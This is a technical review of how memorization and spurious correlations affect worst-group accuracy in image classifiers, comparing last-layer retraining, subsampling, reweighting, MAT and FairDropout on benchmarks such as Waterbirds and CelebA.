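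TRAK is especially open to this objection. If all the pictures in a group had the same compressed gradient, at right angles to those of every other group, each picture's leverage would be 1 divided by the size of its group, which is 1/56 for waterbirds on land and 1/3,498 for landbirds on land. The rarer group would score 62 times as high before multiplying by the factor $(1-p_i)$. For the last layer of a network, the gradient is the features that the layer receives. These are the same whether the layer uses the background or ignores it, so high leverage may mean only that the network represents the background.

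A leave-one-out score based on accuracy is less vulnerable. Waterbirds on land are rare, but the training set also has 1,057 waterbirds on water, so a network that recognized waterbirds by their shape would usually classify a left-out waterbird on land correctly, and the score would be low. A high score means that what the network learned from the other waterbirds did not carry over to the left-out one. This could be because the network associates land with landbirds, as the explanation requires, or merely because it has seen few waterbirds among trees and has trouble picking them out.

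Retraining on birds without backgrounds cannot separate these two reasons, because it removes the misleading background and the rare combination together. A better control would add a background that is equally rare but not misleading. For example, one could move 56 waterbirds and 185 landbirds onto city streets. This matches the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds in the whole training set, so the street background would not predict the label. If waterbirds on streets had leave-one-out scores as high as waterbirds on land, rarity would be enough to explain the scores. If waterbirds on land scored much higher, the difference would come from the misleading background.

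A check that takes less computation would use the influence of training pictures on other pictures. TRAK produces a table of how each training picture affects the prediction for each target picture, and Bayat and colleagues analyzed only the diagonal, where the two pictures are the same. With test pictures as targets, the table would show whether training on one waterbird on land helps the network classify new ones. If it does, the network has learned something general from a rare example, as Feldman and Zhang describe. If a picture strongly affects the network's prediction for itself but hardly affects predictions for new pictures in its group, the network has memorized it in the sense that matters for worst-group accuracy.

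## Do these networks fail to learn core features or fail to use them?

A network that memorizes its training pictures of waterbirds on land can still have learned to recognize waterbirds, but may give the bird too little weight in its final prediction. Researchers test whether a network failed to learn the core feature or failed to use it by retraining only the last layer. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, this usually raises worst-group accuracy to about the level of the best group-robust methods, so those networks had learned the core feature but underused it. Networks that start from random weights learn it less reliably, and a very strong spurious correlation or a noisy core feature can also impair learning.

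### The representation and the last layer

All the layers of a network except the last turn a picture *x* into a list of numbers, *φ(x)*, called the representation. In a ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 numbers. The last layer is a linear classifier on that list:

$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\big(w\cdot\varphi(x)+b\big)$$

If one number in the network's representation is high for waterbirds on any background and another is high for water, the network has learned both features. How much it uses each depends on the weights *w*. If the weight on water is much larger, the network labels a mallard in a forest "landbird" even though its representation contains the information needed to classify it correctly.

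To test for this, researchers freeze *φ*, discard *w* and *b*, and fit new ones on pictures drawn equally from every group. The background no longer predicts the label in those pictures, so the new classifier has to rely on the bird. If it does well on every group, the core feature is decodable, meaning a linear classifier can recover it from the representation. If it does badly, the representation either lacks the feature or encodes it in a more complicated form.

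A good result from retraining the last layer does not prove that the network learned about birds from Waterbirds, because it may have learned about them in pretraining. Retraining also uses group labels, which ERM does not use. The most informative comparisons are therefore between different representations with last layers retrained in the same way.

### Retraining on balanced pictures

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s with ERM. They then trained a new last layer on validation images, using every image from the smallest group and an equal number chosen at random from each of the other groups. They repeated the last-layer training ten times with different random samples and averaged the weights.

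| Test accuracy | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

On Waterbirds, the new last layer had 2,048 weights for about 500 images, enough to memorize them. It still did well, much as the large models in the 2020 simulation did when all groups were the same size. A penalty that sets many weights to zero raised worst-group accuracy, which was 87.7% without it.

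A second experiment tested the networks, without retraining, on the test birds against a plain gray background. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures reached 93.7% on the gray ones. Another, trained without any minority pictures, rose from 38.4% to 94%. The output for a whole picture was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a mallard contributes +2 toward "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3, the network gets the picture wrong, though it would get it right without the forest.

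However, the shortcut may not explain every error on unusual backgrounds. A network trained only on birds with gray backgrounds had no background shortcut to learn, but its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary pictures was still 75.2%.

The networks trained without minority groups had no exceptions to memorize. In the main benchmark set-up, their worst-group accuracy before retraining was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for the networks trained on every group. A network can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut without memorizing any exceptions. The networks trained on every group must also have learned something from the exceptions that carried over to new pictures. They might have learned still more if they had been unable to memorize the exceptions, so the comparison does not refute the claim that memorization gets in the way.

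The networks trained without minority groups reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA after last-layer retraining on a balanced sample of training images. The CelebA representation thus supported accurate predictions for blond men even though ERM training had included none.

### Pretrained and randomly initialized networks

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of ResNet-50, one pretrained on ImageNet but not trained further and one trained on each dataset from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

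| Representation | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, retrained | CelebA, before | CelebA, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the decodable information about birds came from ImageNet. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) showed this even more clearly in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using a large ConvNeXt network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same birds as classes. The network reached 94% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor primary measure of how well a training method learns features.

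The Waterbirds network trained from random initialization did fail to learn the bird well. Its average accuracy was only 62.6% even after retraining. The cause may be the small dataset rather than the background, since 4,795 images are few for training a ResNet-50 from scratch. Training the same network from scratch on the birds with gray backgrounds would show how much of the failure comes from the small dataset.

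CelebA has 34 times as many training pictures, and the network learned hair color from them without pretraining. This makes sense because it had to detect blond hair to classify the women. Retraining the last layer shows that the network's representation of hair color also worked for at least 85% of blond men.

For a stricter test with random starting weights, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, a dataset whose pictures each show one image above another. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature. The bottom image is the core feature and is harder to learn. Depending on the version, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

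When the two halves of the training images always agreed, a ResNet-20 had a worst-group accuracy of 0% because it followed the top digit whenever the halves disagreed. Yet for the versions with digits or clothing in the bottom half, a new last layer could decode the core feature with high accuracy.

Some of that success may come from general-purpose image features. As a control, the team trained networks on the top digits alone and then retrained the last layer to classify the bottom half. These controls scored 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. With 100% agreement, only the digit version clearly beat its control, scoring 99%. The other two did about as well as their controls, so those networks may have learned nothing specific about coats or trucks. At 95% and 99% agreement, all three versions beat their controls.

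The strength of the correlation mattered for colored digits too. A small network trained with no correlation between color and label had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. When the color matched the label in 99.5% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4%. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the network underused the digit's shape, but the remaining 14-point gap suggests that it also learned the shape less well.

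*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a reason why networks might learn core features poorly. Its two-layer network starts from random weights and receives new examples at every step, so it cannot lower its loss by memorizing old ones. The network learns the spurious feature first and soon classifies majority examples with large margins. Their loss is then close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to learning the core feature. Only minority examples still contribute, and the theorem assumes that their share shrinks toward zero as the number of input dimensions grows. Minority accuracy then also tends to zero, even with enough data for the network to learn the core feature if there were no spurious one.

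If the minority's share stays fixed, the core feature can catch up. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, it grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the minority's share of the data. The rate is about 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.014 for a 0.1% minority, or 20 times slower. In simulations with a large enough minority, some neurons learned the core feature while others kept the spurious one. Memorization is therefore not the only possible reason for a network's failure to learn a core feature.

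### What group-robust training changes

If memorization kept networks from learning core features, training methods that protect the worst group should produce better representations. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of networks trained in different ways. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Afterward, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six datasets, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Group DRO thus seems to work mainly by giving the existing features better weights.

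In their experiments on several datasets, worst-group accuracy fell as reweighted training continued, so the networks did well only if training stopped early. After last-layer retraining, networks from the end of training did about as well as those from the early stopping point, which shows that the core features were still decodable late in training.

Penalizing large weights also had more effect on how much networks used core features than on how well they learned them. On CelebA, networks trained without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best penalty setting, but the highest afterward.

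In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) had already asked whether larger networks' errors come from the representation or the last layer. They found that the groups formed fairly distinct clusters in the representation, but that the networks' scores were consistently shifted from group to group. For instance, a network might give blond men higher scores than other men, but not high enough to classify them as blond. Retraining the last layer can correct this, as can setting a separate threshold for each value of the attribute, though the thresholds require knowing the attribute at test time. They found that with such corrections, increasing model size can improve worst-group accuracy. The harm from extra capacity in their experiments was therefore not a permanent loss of information about the minority.

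Retraining could also help because the held-out pictures are new to the network, whatever their group proportions. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new pictures from the effect of group balance by varying the ratio of minority to majority pictures in each stage of training. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out pictures were better balanced than the original training set.

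The earlier layers had never trained on the held-out pictures and so could not have memorized them, yet a new last layer trained on those pictures still underused the core feature. This is some evidence that memorization in the earlier layers is not the main cause of poor last layers. However, the new last layer could have memorized the minority pictures itself. A typical fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 48 of them, few enough for the layer's 2,048 weights to fit individually.

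Hill and colleagues also found that the retrained last layer was still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. That classifier is the limit in the linear theory, so the theory's limit is only a rough guide to what these layers learn in practice.

Worst-group accuracy depends on the scale of the features as well as the balance of the data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies linear classifiers on frozen pretrained representations. Whitening transforms a representation so that its features are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. Without it, a classifier can use the most variable features with small weights, and those features may encode the background. Whitening removes that advantage and improved worst-group accuracy on some benchmarks, though the benefit was weaker on MultiNLI. Because whitening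 only transforms existing features, the improvement must come from the classifier using them differently. The most variable features may not be the spurious ones, so whitening need not always help.

### When training damages the core feature

Waterbirds may be an unusually easy case for last-layer retraining, because the bird predicts the label better than the background does. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when it does not. In their model, the label is *y* = *s* + ε_core, where *s* is the part that the core features determine. In training, the spurious feature equals *y* + ε_spu. At test time it is only ε_spu, which is pure noise. If the two noise terms have variances $\eta^2_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta^2_{\text{spu}}$, the best predictor in training is a mixture:

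$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{spu}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta^2_{\text{spu}}}{\eta^2_{\text{core}}+\eta^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

Suppose the representation stores only this mixture. Retraining the last layer can rescale it but cannot separate its parts. Giving *s* its full weight means dividing by *α*, which also amplifies the spurious noise. The expected squared error is then

$$\eta^2_{\text{core}}\left(1+\frac{\eta^2_{\text{core}}}{\eta^2_{\text{spu}}}\right)$$

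The lowest possible error is $\eta^2_{\text{core}}$. If the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious noise, the mixture's error is 25% above this minimum. If it has four times the variance, the error is five times the minimum, although a less complete rescaling could reduce it. For a two-layer linear network, Ye and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same ratio when the core feature is less noisy, and a lower bound on the increase in error when it is noisier. They assume unlimited data, so their results don't involve memorization.

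They then flipped labels on Waterbirds so that the bird disagreed with the label in up to 10% of pictures, while the background still disagreed in 5%. With clean labels, ERM training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.81 points over the pretrained representation. When the bird disagreed with the label in 10% of pictures, ERM training lowered accuracy by 5.5 points relative to the pretrained representation, and it was already harmful at 6%. On a version of CelebA with a stronger link between gender and hair color, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 0.5.

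These networks could also have memorized the flipped labels, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from mixing the features. Either way, ERM made information that had been decodable harder to recover. At 10%, Ye and colleagues reached 92.4% by freezing some pretrained features before training the rest, compared with 87.6% for ERM.

Mixed features may also explain why retrained networks still rely partly on shortcuts. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested retraining on photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, colored patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The team pasted patches into some malignant test pictures to create the missing group.

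| Group | ERM | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining improved accuracy on the malignant groups but lowered it by nearly 17 points on benign lesions without a patch. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting "malignant" more often, which balancing the two labels would also cause.

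Le and colleagues then looked at maps of which image regions activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to lesions and others to patches, and retraining could keep the lesion neurons and drop the patch neurons. A third kind responded to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case it responded to the patch. Retraining kept some of these mixed neurons. These are selected examples, and the team acknowledges that such maps can be inaccurate. But they illustrate a limit of the method, since retraining the last layer can change a neuron's weight but not what the neuron responds to.

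### Where the 2020 models could memorize

In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, training changed only the final logistic regression on top of frozen features. Training could not add or remove information about birds in those features, so any memorization had to occur in the logistic regression.

Useful information about the bird was evidently available, because Sagawa and colleagues' best small reweighted model had a much lower worst-group error than any model that fitted every training image. For this experiment, the claim that memorization replaces the core feature can only mean that the large classifiers gave the bird too little weight. This also happens in the linear theory, and it is consistent with the high accuracy of last-layer retraining on frozen ImageNet features.

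The same argument does not work for the CelebA networks. Training changed all their layers, so they could have memorized blond men in the representation as well as in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this in their own CelebA networks. They retrained the last layer on balanced training pictures instead of new ones. Worst-group accuracy was then 80.7%, compared with 89.0% when the earlier layers had never trained on blond men. They attribute the difference to the network representing minority pictures it has trained on differently from new ones, which makes a classifier fitted to the training pictures less accurate on new pictures.

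Even so, the representation still encoded hair color, since retraining on new faces gave 88.3%. Hill and colleagues provide a closer parallel to the 2020 failure, in CelebA networks that did very badly on the worst group after training with extra weight on the smaller class. Retraining the last layer on class-balanced data raised their worst-group accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network.

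This doesn't establish exactly what the 2020 networks learned, because they were ResNet10s of unusual widths and used group weights. Retraining the last layer of the widest one on faces balanced across groups would show whether that layer was at fault. It was if worst-group accuracy rose from below 40% to at least the smallest network's 74%. The results from other CelebA networks, including the one trained from random weights, make that the more likely outcome.

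## Does training that discourages memorization help the worst group?

Several methods designed to address memorization raise worst-group accuracy, but most of them also give minority groups more influence on training, which alone could produce the same gains. The most specific evidence comes from CelebA, where a trained network did much better on its worst group after researchers switched off neurons set aside for memorization.

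### Subsampling and reweighting

Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains with ERM on the rest. This leaves 1,387 images per group on CelebA and 56 on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report that it keeps 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of the Waterbirds training set.

A large model can still memorize after subsampling, but in the linear theory subsampling changes which solution requires the least memorization. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorize a fixed share of all examples, so removing majority examples reduces the number it has to memorize. The earlier worked example had 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority. If those 50 are split evenly between two groups, subsampling keeps 25 examples from each of the four groups, or 100 in all. The table gives the smallest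 squared norm for each kind of separator, ignoring sampling error.

| Training set | Spurious feature only | Core feature only | New minority error, best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples | 19.8 | 46.7 | 82% |
| Subsample of 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 16% |

In the subsample, half of the examples contradict the spurious feature, so putting any weight on it only makes the separator worse. The best separator uses the core feature alone.

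Reweighting also gives the four groups equal weight, but it doesn't change the max-margin classifier, so the first row of the table still applies. Deleting an example, by contrast, means the classifier no longer has to fit it.

The experimental results match the theory. When Sagawa and colleagues subsampled the data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors on CelebA, on Waterbirds and in the simulation. On CelebA, a large subsampled network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small reweighted network. The large network misclassified about 27 of the 180 blond men, and the small one about 46. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

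The success of subsampling is weak evidence about memorization on its own. Subsampling also removes the model's early tendency to rely on the spurious feature, which comes from unequal group sizes, and on CelebA it raises the share of blond people from 15% to 50%. The failure of reweighting is more informative, because reweighting balances the same groups and labels. A good explanation has to account for why deleting pictures works in large models when reducing their weight does not.

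*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation other than memorization cost, based on the most extreme examples in each group. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a threshold on a single number. The max-margin threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. If the noise is normal, the most extreme of 10,000 examples typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations from the class mean, compared with about 2.3 for 100 examples. With classes of these sizes, the threshold is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations closer to the smaller class than the midpoint between the class means. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples moves the threshold back near the midpoint, but reweighting does not move it.

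This classifier has one adjustable number and cannot memorize anything. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups, where the boundary tilts, and for data with many noise dimensions. They also prove that subsampling makes no difference for bounded noise, such as uniform noise, because the largest noise values in large and small samples are then almost equal.

However, the effect in the one-dimensional case is tiny. Their theorem assumes classes far enough apart to be separable, so in this example the smaller class's error would rise only from about 0.01% to 0.13%, whereas the large reweighted CelebA networks have errors above 60%. Still, both explanations depend on the max-margin classifier, so comparing subsampling with reweighting cannot distinguish between them.

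### Restoring the influence of the weights

A strong penalty on large weights keeps a model from fitting every training example, so reweighting should work again. In their appendix, Sagawa and colleagues varied this penalty from 10⁻⁹ to 100 for models with 10,000 random features, on Waterbirds and the synthetic data. Reweighted models had their lowest worst-group error under a strong penalty that left some training errors, but their lowest average error with almost no penalty. Subsampled models did reasonably well at most settings.

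ERM models did badly at every setting, including those strong enough to stop a model from fitting all the data. Preventing memorization was therefore not enough to make these models use the core feature, because misclassifying a small group adds little to the average loss that ERM minimizes.

On CelebA, the strong penalty described earlier helped the large reweighted networks, but a small network still had the best worst-group error, whereas on Waterbirds larger models seemed to do better under the same penalty. Either the large CelebA networks still memorized many blond men while misclassifying other pictures, or size also does harm in some other way. The team did not run the full sweep on CelebA because each penalty would have needed its own learning rate.

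Changing the loss can restore the weights' influence without preventing interpolation. Wang and colleagues prove this for two classes of unequal size, with no spurious feature. They use the loss described earlier, which shrinks like 1/*m* for a large margin *m*. In the limit, their classifier minimizes the sum over examples of each example's weight $w_i$ divided by its margin.

A short calculation shows what that does. When there are many more dimensions than examples, the examples are nearly orthogonal, so each margin is roughly proportional to the coefficient $a_i$ that the classifier gives to that example. The problem becomes

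$$\min_a\ \sum_i\frac{w_i}{a_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i a_i^2=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i\propto w_i^{1/3}$$

If the majority class is τ times as large as the minority class, a weight of τ³ on each minority example gives that example τ times the coefficient of a majority example, so the two classes contribute equally to the classifier. Wang and colleagues prove that with weights close to τ³, test error falls toward zero as the training set grows, while the max-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. With a class ratio of 10, the minority weight would be about 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

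Like the VS-loss described earlier, this loss improves predictions for new minority examples while making the classifier rely more on memorized ones. Rebalancing can therefore help without reducing memorization.

### Memorization-aware training

Bayat and colleagues designed memorization-aware training, or MAT, to take away the benefit of learning a shortcut. It has four steps:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, encouraging each to rely on shortcuts. Every picture then has a held-out prediction from the network that did not train on it.
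2. Calibrate these predictions by checking how often each predicted label turns out to be correct.
3. Train a new network, adding the logarithm of the calibrated probabilities to its raw scores before computing the loss.
4. Stop when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improves, and use the new network without the added term.

The loss for a picture *x* with label *y* is

$$\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x)+\log\bar p^{\,\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot\mid x)),\,y\big)$$

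where *f*(*x*) contains the new network's scores and $\bar p^{\,\mathrm{ho}}$ contains the calibrated held-out probabilities.

Suppose the held-out predictions follow the background, which matches the bird 95% of the time. A mallard on a lake has a held-out probability of 0.95 for "waterbird", so its loss is only 0.05 before the new network has learned anything, and learning that water goes with waterbirds would reduce it very little. A mallard in a forest has a held-out probability of 0.05 and a starting loss of 3.0. To classify it correctly during training, the network has to favor "waterbird" by more than 2.9, the size of the shift against it.

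This example also shows that MAT rebalances the groups. At the start of training, a picture's influence on the scores is 1 minus the probability of its correct label, which is 0.95 for the mallard in the forest and 0.05 for the mallard on the lake. There are 19 majority pictures for each minority picture, so the two groups have equal total influence, as they would under group reweighting.

The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Bayat and colleagues report. They fine-tuned pretrained networks for ERM, group DRO and MAT, and took the XRM figures from earlier work. Both MAT and the earlier method use XRM's held-out predictions, but the earlier method uses mistakes in them to guess each picture's group, then trains with group DRO.

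| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% |

MAT did at least as well as group DRO without needing group labels for training. But XRM with group DRO did about as well as MAT, so most of the gain could come from finding and emphasizing the minority-group images. Logit correction, an older method, gets its logit shift from a deliberately biased network instead of from held-out predictions. It reached worst-group accuracies of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, so held-out predictions may not be essential either.

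MAT also has a theoretical problem. Wang and colleagues note that adding a correction to the scores acts like weighting the loss, so it has no lasting effect without early stopping or a penalty. For large margins, MAT's shift is equivalent to a weight of 19 on the mallard in the forest and 1/19 on the mallard on the lake.

In a small experiment by Bayat and colleagues, a shift did change the classifier that training converged to, but that shift grew in proportion to the size of the weights. The shift in MAT stays fixed while the network's own scores can keep growing. MAT's results on photographs may therefore depend on early stopping, as those of other reweighting methods do.

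### Fine-tuning against a pruned copy

The channel-deletion experiments suggested that a few channels matter more for minority pictures, so You and colleagues tried to reduce a network's dependence on them. They trained a network with ERM for 40 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it for 20 more. At the start of each fine-tuning pass, they copied the network and zeroed the 0.01% of the copy's channels with the largest weights or gradients. They made two randomly altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping or rotating it, and gave one to the full network and the other to the pruned copy.

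One part of the loss is the squared error on the labels. The other is lower when the two networks produce similar outputs for the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. If the full network relies on the deleted channels to recognize a picture, the two networks' outputs for that picture will differ, and training should push the full network to spread that information across other channels.

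With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. The CelebA result was still well below the 74.1% that Yang and colleagues reached by balancing the labels.

You and colleagues also changed one setting at a time on Waterbirds, and the gain varied widely.

| Change to the fine-tuning | Worst-group accuracy | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|
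| None | 80.9% | 16.9 points |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | 71.3% | 7.3 points |
| Start after 30 passes instead of 40 | 65.9% | 1.9 points |
| Fine-tune for 10 passes instead of 20 | 55.0% | −9.0 points |
| Five times as much weight on the label loss | 72.4% | 8.4 points |

More than half of the gain disappeared without the squared error, a loss that favors equal margins. Puli et al. had already found that such losses raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without pruning. You et al. also say that contrasting the two networks leads to "an implicit rebalancing of the loss", because the networks tend to differ most on minority pictures.

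When the team chose which channels to prune by their gradients on minority pictures, worst-group accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.6% when they used the most poorly predicted pictures from the whole training set. With twice as many channels pruned, the figures were 65.9% and 78.5%. If the benefit came from disrupting the channels that memorize minority pictures, using those pictures to choose the channels should have worked especially well.

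The experiments did not include fine-tuning with an unpruned copy; the smallest amount of pruning tested was 0.01%. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the pruning contributes, and the gains are little evidence that memorization caused the original errors.

### Giving each picture its own neurons

Nanfack and Belilovsky's FairDropout keeps the usual ERM loss and tries to confine memorization to neurons that the network will not use at test time. It divides one layer's neurons into two sets. During training, the network processes each image using all of the first set and a random selection from the second that is fixed for that image. At test time, it uses only the first set.

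Example-tied dropout is meant to collect the details of a single picture in the neurons tied to that picture. Updates from other pictures would tend to overwrite such details in the shared neurons.

On CelebA, Nanfack and Belilovsky shared 20% of a layer's neurons across all pictures and assigned each picture a random 20% of the rest. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, that would be 200 shared neurons and about 160 of the remaining 800 for each picture. Each of those 800 would serve about 32,500 training pictures, so only the combination of neurons is specific to a picture.

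Worst-group accuracy leveled off at around 45% with the second set of neurons kept and at around 80% with it dropped. Both figures come from the same trained weights, and the training did not emphasize blond men or balance the labels, so rebalancing during training cannot explain the difference.

Dropping neurons might improve worst-group accuracy only by acting like a lower threshold for "blond". When the network misclassifies a blond man, it labels him "not blond", so raising the scores for "blond" in general will improve accuracy on blond men, the worst group, even if the network recognizes hair color no better. To check this, one could set the thresholds so that the network labels the same share of faces blond with and without the dropped neurons, then compare worst-group accuracy again.

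Even if the improvement survives that check, it would support only part of the memorization explanation. Bayat and colleagues argue that memorization removes the incentive to learn the core feature. If so, a network that could fit blond men through their assigned neurons should have learned little about blond hair in its shared neurons, and dropping the assigned neurons should not help. The 80% accuracy suggests that the shared neurons had learned hair color and that the assigned neurons were interfering. This agrees with the evidence from last-layer retraining that CelebA networks underuse the core feature more than they fail to learn it.

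Nanfack and Belilovsky also tested FairDropout on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, without using group labels for training or for choosing settings. Nanfack and Belilovsky list ERM's worst-group accuracy as 69.1% on CelebA and 57.6% on Waterbirds, but Yang and colleagues report 57.6% on CelebA and 69.1% on Waterbirds. The table here uses Yang and colleagues' figures for ERM.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
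|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Sampling each label equally | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| FairDropout | 77.8% | 75.6% |

On Waterbirds, FairDropout did clearly better than balancing the labels. On CelebA it did only slightly better, by less than the variation between runs. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures, reached 77.5% on Waterbirds but gave no real gain on CelebA.

FairDropout's results also depend on how many neurons are shared. When each picture used 10% of the other neurons, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 71.7% with 20% of the layer shared and 56.1% with 50% shared. A larger shared set may have enough room to memorize pictures itself. But a smaller shared set also makes the network smaller at test time, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization.

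### Choosing what to discard without group labels

Subsampling requires a group label for every training picture. Coreset selection instead scores each picture and uses the scores to choose a small subset for training. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five scores and several selection rules on ten datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data, with difficulty measured by the EL2N score described earlier.

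| Pictures kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Most difficult | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Random, balanced across groups | 83.3% | 71.1% |

On Waterbirds, EL2N tends to give minority pictures high difficulty scores, so keeping the high-scoring pictures partly balances the groups. That explains most of the pattern without invoking memorization.

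The order is reversed on CelebA, perhaps because Dharmasiri and colleagues aimed to balance hair color in each subset as far as the data allowed. The standard training set has only 24,267 pictures of blond people, so a subset of about 65,000 pictures would have to include all of them, and the selection rule would affect only which non-blond faces were included. The most difficult of these probably include many with light hair, and training on them may make a network less likely to label anyone blond.

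Balancing the groups does not always ensure good worst-group accuracy either. In very small subsets of Waterbirds with the same number of pictures from each group, choosing the most difficult pictures gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. Difficult pictures include mislabeled and highly unusual ones, which a network may have to memorize because the core feature does not help classify them. But such pictures are also poor examples for learning what a waterbird looks like, whether or not the network memorizes them.

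Fazla and Hashemi used their separate scores for the background and the bird to choose 10% of the training pictures. Their method first selects pictures whose backgrounds seem not to predict the label, then fills the remaining places according to how hard the bird is to recognize. On Waterbirds, 10% is about 480 pictures, so if the first step found exactly the 240 minority pictures, they would make up half of the subset.

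ERM on this subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data and 62.2% for ERM on a random 10% of the data. So discarding data can help without group labels, provided that the score identifies the minority pictures. But a random subset balanced with group labels reached 92.7%, so the scores gave no advantage over group balancing on Waterbirds. The two methods were also nearly equal on UrbanCars, at 84.3% and 84.0%. The new method did better on colored digits and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, where it reached 79.4% compared with 70.1%. Fazla and Hashemi did not test it on CelebA.

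### Telling memorization from rebalancing

The methods differ in whether they restrict memorization and in whether they give minority groups more influence.

| | Minority influence unchanged | Minority influence increased |
|---|---|---|
| Free to memorize | ERM: poor | Subsampling, losses that preserve weights: better |
| Memorization restricted | ERM with a strong penalty: poor; FairDropout: better | Reweighting with a strong penalty: better |

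Increasing the minority's influence helps in both rows of the table, as long as that influence lasts under the loss and training method used. Restricting memorization without rebalancing has mixed results, and FairDropout is the only method of this kind that succeeds here. MAT and the fine-tuning method are harder to place in the table because they combine emphasis on minority images with other changes.

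Adding majority pictures back to a subsampled training set would be a more direct test of the memorization-cost explanation. In the linear theory, a majority example adds nothing to the cost of relying on the core feature if that feature already gives it a large enough margin. One run could add hundreds of pictures of landbirds on land in which the bird's shape is easy to recognize, and another could add the same number in which it is hard to recognize. If memorization cost explains the poor worst-group accuracy, the easy pictures should do little harm and the hard ones should push the network toward relying on the background. If only group proportions matter, both additions should lower worst-group accuracy by about the same amount.
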